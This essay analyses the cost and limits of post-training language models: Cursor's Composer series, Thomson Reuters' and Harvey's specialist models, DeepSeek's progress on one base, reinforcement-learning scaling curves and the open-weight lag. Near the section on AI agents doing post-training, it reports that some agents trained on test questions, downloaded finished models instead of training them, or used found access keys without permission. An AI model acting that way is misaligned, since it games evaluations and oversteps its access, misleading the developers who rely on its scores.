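In June, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the new model had 1.5 trillion parameters, used more than 100,000 processors for training and was not limited to programming, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026). Grok 4.5, released in July, is probably that model. It was the first model SpaceXAI trained with Cursor, according to Moon (2026) in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. Grok 4.5 scored 66.7% on CursorBench 3.2, over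 10 points more than Composer 2.5, though its accidental exposure to Cursor's code inflates that lead.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. Cursor (2026) said it was attracted by access to the world's largest fleet of processors, which would let it build stronger models that also cost less to run. The November leaderboard lists Grok 4.6 and 4.7 but no Composer newer than 2.5. Companies seldom publish their failures, and Cursor's change of course is not really a failure, since Composer 2.5 did well against its rivals when it came out. Still, Cursor had taken an open model closer to the frontier in independent tests than the other two companies had, and it chose to pretrain its own as soon as it could get the compute.

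## What does post-training cost, and do its returns diminish?

The costs reported for post-training, such as $14 for s1 and $294,000 for R1, leave out salaries and failed experiments. Figures like these gave post-training a reputation for being cheap, but some companies' runs have become very large. Despite that reputation, Cursor went back to pretraining once it had enough processors.

### The final run and the rest of the bill

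Chen and colleagues estimate that Thomson Reuters spent less than $450,000 on the final run of Thomson-1.0-Large, which took three weeks of processor time, and about $40 million on the whole programme. The final run was about 1% of the total. The rest went on staff, other computing, subject experts and outside suppliers, but the team doesn't give a breakdown. The team had up to three dozen engineers and scientists, who would cost about $11 million a year at an assumed $300,000 each.

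A second model should be much cheaper, because most of the $40 million paid for research, infrastructure and experiments that the company can reuse. That money was spent over a much longer period than the three months it took to develop Thomson. A newcomer would have to redo some of that work.

Harvey gives no price for Tenet, but says training took about 150 Nvidia B300 processors for two months, or roughly 220,000 processor-hours. At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its older H800 chips, that would cost $440,000, but newer chips usually cost more to rent. Each update to the model used 64 attempts at legal tasks, and one attempt could use hundreds of thousands of tokens, so even training a small add-on took a lot of computing. The tasks and expert data would cost extra.

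At the other extreme, Siri's *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes a complete pipeline that one researcher ran in weeks on a single machine with eight Nvidia A100s. The starting checkpoint is Llama 3.2 3B in the introduction, but the 1-billion-parameter version in the description of the experiment. Mid-training raised the model's score on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, from about 2% to 34%. Fine-tuning and preference tuning raised it to 37%, and reinforcement learning to 72%. Reinforcement learning took longer than the other three stages combined.

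| Project | Processors | Processor-hours | Final training | Whole programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Nvidia H800s | 147,000 | $294,000 | no figure |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | up to 368 B200s, three weeks | up to 185,000 | under $450,000 | about $40 million |
| Tenet | about 150 B300s, two months | about 220,000 | no figure | no figure |
| Siri's pipeline | eight A100s, some weeks | a few thousand | no figure | one researcher's time |

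An hour on a B200 or B300 provides considerably more computation than an hour on an H800 or A100, so the hours aren't directly comparable. Even so, a month on Siri's machine would cost under $12,000 at $2 per processor-hour, partly because Siri could use SmolLM3's public recipe and data, which Hugging Face had already paid to develop.

### When post-training outgrows pretraining

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 processor-hours, or 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain the base model. That implies about 2.7 million hours of pretraining, which would cost $5.3 million at $2 an hour.

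By contrast, Cursor's figures imply that it used several times as much compute as went into its base models. In March 2026, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from its base, Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor would then have used about three times as much compute as the base. For Composer 2.5, Cursor attributes 85% of the compute to its additional training, or about 5.7 times the base (0.85/0.15).

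Both figures come from Cursor, which reports shares without the underlying amounts and doesn't separate continued pretraining from reinforcement learning. Cursor also had a reason to stress its own contribution, because it had left Kimi out of Composer 2's launch announcement.

Kimi K2.5 uses slightly fewer parameters per token than DeepSeek-V3-Base, which cost about $5.3 million to pretrain. If Kimi K2.5's pretraining cost about the same, Cursor's training would have cost around $16 million for Composer 2 and $30 million for Composer 2.5. These are order-of-magnitude guesses, because Moonshot may have trained on far more text and reinforcement learning often uses processors less efficiently than pretraining.

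A short post-training run can improve a good base model a great deal, but if Cursor's shares are right, getting near the frontier in programming took more compute than pretraining the base had. On those figures, starting from an open model saved Cursor about a quarter of Composer 2's total compute and only 15% of Composer 2.5's. It also saved Cursor the experiments and data work behind a large pretraining run. As post-training grows, the base accounts for a smaller share of total compute, so pretraining one's own model becomes a less drastic step.

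### A curve with a ceiling

Whether more reinforcement learning is worth paying for depends on how scores rise with compute. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 to test it every 100 steps. They found that the results followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute that delivers half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

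Suppose a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway from one to the other after 10,000 processor-hours, with B equal to 1. It scores 45% at that point, 50% after 20,000 hours, 54% after 40,000 and 56.7% after 80,000. Each doubling takes twice as many additional hours as the one before and raises the score by less.

To test the formula's predictions, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the prediction. The same approach worked on Llama 4 Scout, a larger open model from Meta, when they fitted the formula to 16,000 hours of training and predicted the score at 45,000.

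They also found that the ceiling depends on the training method. Replacing DAPO's rule for updating the model with either of two newer ones raised A substantially, and the size of each batch of attempts also affected it. Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, because it reduced the kind of software mismatch that had disrupted Ring-Zero's training. Without this fix, a group could easily have mistaken a limit caused by rounding errors for a limit of its base model.

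Other choices, including the order of the problems, penalties for long answers and the way the software scales rewards, mainly changed how fast the score approached the ceiling. Generating answers in a continuous stream, which keeps processors busier, reached similar ceilings with less compute. A recipe that leads in a short run may level off at a lower score, so a developer who can run only short tests may pick the wrong one.

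Model size had the largest effect. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers this work, notes that the larger model matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, so adding new problems can produce a new curve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found limits to the formula's predictions. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO for 200 steps, and fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both fitted well. Predictions for up to twice the compute were reliable in mathematics but less so in programming and planning, and any levelling off appeared only late in training.

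The two shapes are hard to tell apart because the middle of a sigmoid is almost straight. In the example above, the score rises by 5 points from 5,000 to 10,000 hours and again from 10,000 to 20,000. A straight line predicts 55% at 40,000 hours, only a point above the curve, and 60% at 80,000, just over 3 points above it. A run that stops at 20,000 hours therefore gives very little evidence of where the ceiling is.

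Steady improvement in one subject also doesn't predict the gains in another. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, and the models' performance moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

### Twenty times as much reinforcement learning

Cursor made Composer 1.5 by scaling up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the model it had used for Composer 1, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, which summarises Cursor's announcement. *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the models' scores.

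| Test | Composer 1 | Composer 1.5 | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 38.0% | 44.2% | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 56.9% | 65.9% | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 40.0% | 47.9% | 7.9 | 6.1 |

The last column assumes that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. On that assumption, going from Composer 1.5's 44.2% on CursorBench to Composer 2's 61.3% through reinforcement learning alone would have taken nearly 4,000 times as much compute. Cursor reached 61.3% with a new base model, continued pretraining and a revised recipe. The new base model, Kimi K2.5, scored only 36.0% before this training, so it does not explain the higher score by itself.

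Two models from one company can't establish a law, the twentyfold figure may not measure compute exactly, and the recipe may have changed between the models. Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), a guide from a marketing agency, says that post-training had by then used more compute than pretraining. If most of that was reinforcement learning, Composer 1's reinforcement learning had used at least about 5% of the base model's pretraining compute. That is close to R1-Zero's share, and it left Cursor room to multiply it by 20.

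The step from Composer 2 to 2.5 appears to have gained much more for the added training. Going by the compute shares Cursor gives, its own training grew by a factor of only 1.9 (5.7 divided by 3), yet the score on a later version of CursorBench rose by 11 points. The harder tasks that Cursor added for Composer 2.5 probably raised the score more than extra compute on the old tasks would have.

### How much can a model learn from one reward?

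Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning is inherently wasteful. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

Pretraining gives feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning a model may write 10,000 tokens and then find out only whether the answer was right. If it succeeds with probability p, that verdict carries on average

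H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit if the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits if it succeeds once in 100 attempts. Spread over 10,000 tokens, even a full bit comes to just 0.0001 bits per token, and longer tasks spread it thinner still.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to compare reinforcement learning with letting a finished model think for longer. Matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord attributes the rapid progress of early reasoning models to how little reinforcement learning they started with, since multiplying a tiny budget is affordable. Further multiplication becomes harder to afford as the budget grows. For Cursor's Composer 2.5, another 100-fold increase in post-training would take about 570 times the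 compute used to train its base model. Ord expects most further gains from reinforcement learning to come from longer reasoning, which makes a model more expensive every time someone uses it.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. A developer may therefore pay a high price for a new ability only briefly.

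Even if reinforcement learning provides little information for the compute it uses, its returns also don't necessarily diminish faster than pretraining's. If it needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining at every stage, its curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic compute scale but wouldn't be any flatter. Its returns would diminish faster only if it became less efficient as training continued, which could happen if the model's answers kept getting longer.

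Information also varies greatly in usefulness. Most of what a model learns from a web page has nothing to do with solving mathematics problems, whereas a reward for a correct answer is directly relevant. R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME using 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, and another 3.75% of ordinary pretraining would hardly have achieved as much. Ord's estimate is a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to be an inefficient way to teach a model facts, but a much weaker reason to expect it to be an inefficient way to improve skills.

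Developers can also design rewards that carry more information. Harvey's rubrics have 50 criteria on average, so the share of criteria a memo meets can take 51 values and carry up to 5.7 bits. Cursor's hints at the point of a mistake provide even more information because they give the model feedback on individual tokens.

### What do open developers lack most?

For a company that wants a specialist model, chips seem to be less of an obstacle than tasks and people. Thomson Reuters never had more than 368 processors available, and its final run accounted for about 1% of its costs. Harvey, which used fewer, calls human expert data crucial and worked with outside firms to collect it. Somebody has to write the client files and the rubric for each legal task, whereas a mathematics problem comes with an answer.

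Skill matters because small technical errors can ruin a long run. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, training broke down after roughly 100 steps when Cursor used a fast approximation for one kind of division. Harvey relied on Fireworks, a company that runs training systems, to keep the numerical differences between its two sets of software small. Open-source tools now handle more of this work, and Siri could run four stages of training alone, but on a model hundreds of times smaller.

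A small budget can also limit which examples a model trains on. During preference tuning, Siri's machine had to hold a second copy of the model, so it could process only about 8,000 tokens at a time instead of the 24,000 in the original recipe, and Siri had to drop the long examples. After this tuning, the model followed instructions better with its thinking mode off, but scored worse on graduate-level science with it on.

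Chips are the main constraint for anyone trying to train a model the way Cursor did. Its training used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. Each cluster could manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines, each with a full programming environment. Few open developers could afford that, even if they had the training recipe.

### Can AI agents do the work?

If skilled people are scarce, AI agents might replace some of them. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests this by giving an agent a small base model, a benchmark to improve on and ten hours with one Nvidia H100. The agent has to find data, choose a method and run the training. In the first results, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the models.

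Agents have since improved. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports new results on Qwen3-4B-Base. The table shows results for some of the seven tests and the weighted average over all of them. HealthBench tests answers to medical questions.

| Who did the post-training | BFCL | GSM8K | HumanEval | HealthBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 0.0% | 21.1% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
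| Agent using Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 76.4% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 30.3% |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.0% | 51.5% | 29.0% | 32.6% | 30.8% |
| Agent using GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 75.0% | 56.1% | 27.5% | 36.5% |
| Alibaba (official version) | 84.0% | 82.2% | 70.1% | 29.6% | 44.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model and Alibaba's version. The earlier 23.2% figure also covers other base models, so the rise to 36.5% doesn't measure progress precisely.

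This is impressive for about $20 of processor time at DeepSeek's rate, but the comparison favors the agents because they can tune the model for one benchmark at a time, while Alibaba's version has to handle all kinds of tasks. The base model's scores of zero also suggest that it couldn't answer in the required form, which is among the easiest problems to fix. The results are also uneven. The agent using Kimi K3 did best of the three in mathematics but scored zero on BFCL, which tests function calls.

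*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised agents' scores with software that organises their work, for example by having the agent record which datasets it has tried. RSI-Dojo generates post-training tasks to train the agents on, so that they learn to do post-training well and depend less on such software.

An agent with these skills could take over much of the routine tuning in a project like Siri's. But PostTrainBench doesn't test other kinds of work, such as supplying a law firm's expert judgement or keeping a two-month run stable. Agents also need supervision. In the original tests, some trained on the test questions, some downloaded a finished model instead of training one, and some used access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A developer who saw only the final scores could have mistaken any of these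 for successful post-training.

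## Could open developers keep the frontier moving without new base models?

If nobody published another base model, open developers would still have the existing weights and every post-training method. They could most easily improve on today's open models, as Cursor, Harvey and Thomson Reuters have done in their own fields. It would be harder to keep pace with closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which would continue pretraining. If closed development slowed, open developers could try to advance the world frontier themselves, but they would have no stronger model to learn from.

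The best evidence on the two harder goals comes from developers who kept using one base model for a long time while the rest of the field advanced.

### DeepSeek's year on one base

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and spent the next year improving models built on its base. The table shows these models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The last column gives Epoch AI's estimates of total training compute, in units of 10²⁴ operations.

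| Model | Released | Index score | Best model at the time | Gap | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | o1, 142.7 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, 142.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| V3-0324 (no long reasoning) | March 2025 | 137.1 | o1, 142.7 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 142.0 | o3, 147.1 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 145.0 | GPT-5, 150.0 | 5.0 | no figure |
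| V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | 6.6 | 4.2 |

DeepSeek's score rose 13.4 points from V3 to V3.2, in just over 11 months. That matches the pace of the frontier, which has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. But half of the rise came in the first 25 days, when R1 added long reasoning. In the ten months from R1 to V3.2, DeepSeek gained 6.8 points, or about 8 a year, while the best closed model gained 10.4 points.

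After R1, scores rose fairly steadily, at 6 to 9 points a year between releases. The gain from one release to the next is too small to measure reliably, because each score has a margin of error of a few points. The total rise from R1 to V3.2 is clearer, since the 90% ranges for the two models don't overlap.

In August 2025, DeepSeek returned to pretraining for V3.1, training the original V3 base on another 630 billion tokens at a context length of 32,000, then 209 billion at 128,000, to help it handle long documents. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this used less than 6% as much compute as V3 had. DeepSeek credits post-training, rather than the extra pretraining, with making V3.1 better at using tools. In thinking mode, V3.1 gave answers about as good as R1-0528's but faster, so the extra pretraining had no obvious effect on the quality of its reasoning.

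Epoch's data has no score for V3.1, so we can't tell how much the continued pretraining contributed to the 4.5-point difference between R1-0528 and V3.2. Across the whole series, total compute rose by only about 27% from V3 to V3.2.

An outside group might not have done as well. DeepSeek had pretrained V3 itself, so it knew what was in the data. It may also have learned from closed models, as the US security agencies allege.

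In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4-Pro, its first model on a new base. V4-Pro took 2.3 times as much compute as V3.2 but scored only 2.8 points higher, at 149.2. An August update scored 155.2, a gain of 5.9 points in under four months. If the update kept the same base, as its name implies, V4-Pro improved more than twice as fast after release as R1 did. A new base may therefore add much more capability than its first scores suggest.

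Moonshot's Kimi K2 series rose faster than DeepSeek's, from 140.6 in July 2025 to 151.0 in April 2026. But it is a weaker test of post-training, because Epoch's estimates imply that K2.5 took nearly twice as much compute as K2. An increase that large suggests a second long round of pretraining.

Closed developers have also gained a lot between new base models. Interconnects reports that in early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 (a nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and Claude 3.7 came from post-training, and that a bigger base model was still on the way. Claude Sonnet's index score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 141.8 in February 2025. By his account, post-training produced most of that rise, though he did not say whether all three Sonnet versions shared exactly the same base.

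Both DeepSeek's and Anthropic's figures include the step to long reasoning, which a developer can take only once. Epoch AI finds that models without long reasoning improved by 6 points a year. R1 scored slightly more than 6 points above V3, so one idea in post-training added about as much as a year of progress without long reasoning. DeepSeek's results over the following ten months show how much it could improve without another idea of that size.

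### How fast the frontier is moving

The frontier has recently moved faster than its trend. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5 led the index in June 2026 with 162.5 points and that GPT-6 Astra later took the lead with 166. By November, the high had reached 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. Epoch's trend line had predicted 168 for that month, and 174 is at the top of its 90% prediction range.

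A rise of 11.5 points in five months is about twice the usual pace. Epoch recalculates old scores as new results come in, so small differences between dates may not be real. This difference is large, though it may be temporary. The index is also a limited measure of usefulness. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of the two models at the top of the index met Epoch's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks.

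Epoch's latest general estimate of the open-weight lag covers January to May 2026. The best open models were 8 points behind on average, with a 90% range of 7 to 11. Epoch puts the delay at four months, but at 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The two estimates differ because Epoch counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the delay is six months.

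The actual lag may be even longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. Companies that build closed models also don't always release their best ones.

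Newer estimates for individual fields are in the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6–7 months in cybersecurity and about 7 months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of 4–7 months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Open models can become more useful even if their lag behind closed models stays the same, and that may be enough for developers who don't need the best model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

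### What a seven-month gain would be worth

Thomson Reuters' claim to have gained up to seven months through post-training allows a rough estimate of what open developers could do on fixed bases. At 14 points a year, seven months is worth

14 × 7/12 ≈ 8 points,

which happens to equal the average open-weight gap. The estimate makes these assumptions:

- The frontier rises by 8 points every seven months for as long as closed developers continue.
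- The best open model starts 8 points behind.
- A round of post-training takes seven months and ends with a gain that applies to all fields.
- Each round builds on the last without undoing any of its gains.
- Nobody publishes a new base, though continued pretraining is still allowed.

An 8-point gain in every field is a generous estimate for Thomson. Epoch scores Sonnet 5 about 8.7 points above Qwen3.5-397B, Thomson's starting checkpoint, so Thomson would have gained about that much if it had matched Sonnet 5 in every field. But its gains were uneven, and it got worse at programming. Epoch has not scored Thomson on the index, and Thomson's gain there could be much smaller than 8 points.

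The table shows three ways in which gains could arrive over the next 21 months, enough time for three rounds.

| Gains from post-training | Total after 21 months | Gap if closed developers continue | Position if closed developers stop at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gain of 8 points, then nothing | 8 | 24 | level with the old frontier |
| Each gain half the last (8, 4, 2) | 14 | 18 | 6 points ahead |
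| 8 points every round | 24 | 8 | 16 points ahead |

Today's open models improve in every row, but they keep pace with closed developers only if every round of post-training repeats the full gain. If each gain is half the last, the total stays within 16 points, however many rounds developers complete. Even if the frontier stopped moving, open models would then get at most 8 points ahead of it, which is about seven months of progress at today's rate.

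DeepSeek's pace after R1, about 8 points a year, would add 14 points over 21 months, the same total as in the second row. After 42 months, however, a steady 8 points a year would have added 28 points, while gains that keep halving would have added less than 16. DeepSeek's record therefore gives some reason to expect open models to keep improving on an old base but still fall behind models from companies that keep pretraining.

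The result depends heavily on speed. Chen and colleagues developed Thomson in three months and believe later runs could be much shorter. Gaining 8 points every three months would add 32 points a year, and they would soon overtake the closed companies. But they have reported only one round, so nobody knows whether a second would gain as much. On the other hand, if closed models kept improving at 28 points a year, roughly their pace between June and November 2026, even the repeated gains would leave open models 32 points behind after 21 months.

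### The case for continued progress

Chen and colleagues are the most explicitly optimistic. They describe their methods as building blocks for a "model factory" that other institutions could apply to other open models. They used other companies' open models as judges while training Thomson. They say that Thomson eventually outperformed those models and could replace them as a judge in later versions. A developer could then need less outside help with each round, though a model that grades its successor may pass on its own blind spots.

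Open developers could use much more compute for further training of existing base models. DeepSeek raised V3's total compute by only about a quarter in a year, while Cursor used several times as much compute as its base model had taken. More of the same training brings diminishing returns, as Cursor's earlier models suggest, but a model can still learn from new tasks.

Companies that use AI are one source of such tasks. In *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Wu (2026) argues that the procedures, standards and ways of correcting errors that complex work requires often exist inside real businesses. Harvey's legal assignments and Cursor's programming sessions are examples. These tasks don't depend on a new base model, and companies can produce more of them as they use AI in more jobs.

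Better methods can also raise scores without much more computing. Interconnects describes how a team raised the average evaluation score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, from 35 to 48 between versions while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. Large advances such as long reasoning are much harder to predict, and the estimate above leaves them out. Another advance that large could close most of the present gap if closed developers didn't adopt it too.

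AI may help find such methods. Yang argues that AI development is limited by the algorithms human researchers can discover and explore, and proposes having AI search through many more. Agents can already do much of the routine work of post-training a small model. They are a less certain advantage for open developers in a race with closed companies, which can use stronger agents on the same problem. If closed development stopped, the best agents already on sale might still help open developers improve their models.

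### The case for a stall

Yang's thesis also contains one of the main arguments on the other side, that models learn new facts inefficiently after pretraining and that the supply of human-written data is finite. Post-trained versions of old bases have improved much less on tests of broad knowledge than in mathematics, which fits this view. Yang's experiments with synthetic data offer a partial way around both limits. In one, a model generates more pretraining data from a fixed set of human text, without copying an instruction-tuned model.

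Facts also go out of date. A base model pretrained in 2024 has no information about court rulings or software released in 2026. Search can supply recent documents, but only if the model uses it when needed. Continued pretraining can update the weights. At $2 per processor-hour, training V3 on another 840 billion tokens, the amount used for V3.1, would cost roughly $300,000. Collecting enough good new text and preventing the model from forgetting older material would be harder. Developers would have to repeat these updates as the model ages, which makes ageing more of a recurring expense than a hard limit.

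The lack of a stronger teacher is a more serious problem, but only for developers who reach the frontier. Chen and colleagues point out that distillation assumes a stronger teacher and usually can't produce a model that surpasses it. Open models that are months behind still have plenty to copy, if their developers can get access to stronger models. If closed companies stopped improving their models, copying could bring open models close to the level where the closed ones stopped, but further progress would have to come from reinforcement learning, search or human work. The last column of the table is therefore less certain for gains beyond the first 8 points.

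Weaker base models may also improve more slowly during post-training. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, better-pretrained models gained more from the same reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's faster progress after V4-Pro may be an example of this at a larger scale. Interconnects emphasizes how much post-training can achieve, but also argues that bigger base models can absorb far more diverse changes and that scaling lets post-training move faster. If so, a closed company with a new base model would start from a higher level and improve faster.

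Ord's argument about reinforcement learning adds to the doubt, since he expects each further gain to require much more compute. DeepSeek's results don't yet show such a slowdown, but they cover less than a year after R1, when the company's total training compute was still small compared with what Cursor later used for Composer 2.5.

These arguments give little reason to expect open models to stop improving altogether. They mainly cast doubt on whether open developers could repeatedly make gains large enough to keep pace with the frontier. It is more plausible that they could pass a frontier that had stopped moving, because they would not fall further behind while they worked, but nobody has tested how far they could go without a stronger model to copy.

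### Who still makes new open bases?

For now, open developers don't have to rely on old bases. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters compared with K2.5's 1.04 trillion. K3 scored 157.3 on the index, 6.3 points above K2.6 and about 5 points behind Fable 5, then the leader. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Moonshot's own tests.

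Companies have commercial reasons to publish weights. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it didn't have enough processors. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that releasing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own hardware, while Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access. He said US export controls on advanced chips make this strategy more attractive to Chinese companies but don't fully explain it.

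This also means the supply could shrink if a company's interests changed. Epoch's data already lists some of Alibaba's strongest models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through the company's service. OpenAI and Google publish smaller open models but keep their most capable ones closed.

Replacing the leading suppliers is hard for a newcomer. 董 reports that Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in its first funding round. Yet its Inkling model scored only 148.7 on the index, almost 9 points below Kimi K3, which came out a day later. The smaller version of Inkling scored slightly higher, at 150.2. Google's open Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model from April, scored 142.4.

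Many specialised products therefore depend on the same few companies. Harvey and Cursor built models on Moonshot's Kimi, and so did two makers of AI for software engineering, Cognition in the US and Cosine in the UK, according to Wu. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, these companies could keep using the ones they had, but for their next base model they would need another supplier or enough money to pretrain their own.

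Stanford computer scientist James Landay told Krywko that future open models might come from the big American companies instead of Alibaba or Moonshot. The change would matter little to open developers if the new base models were just as good. If every leading supplier stopped publishing base models, open developers would have to keep building on the last good one, and how quickly they fell behind would depend on the size of their later gains from post-training.
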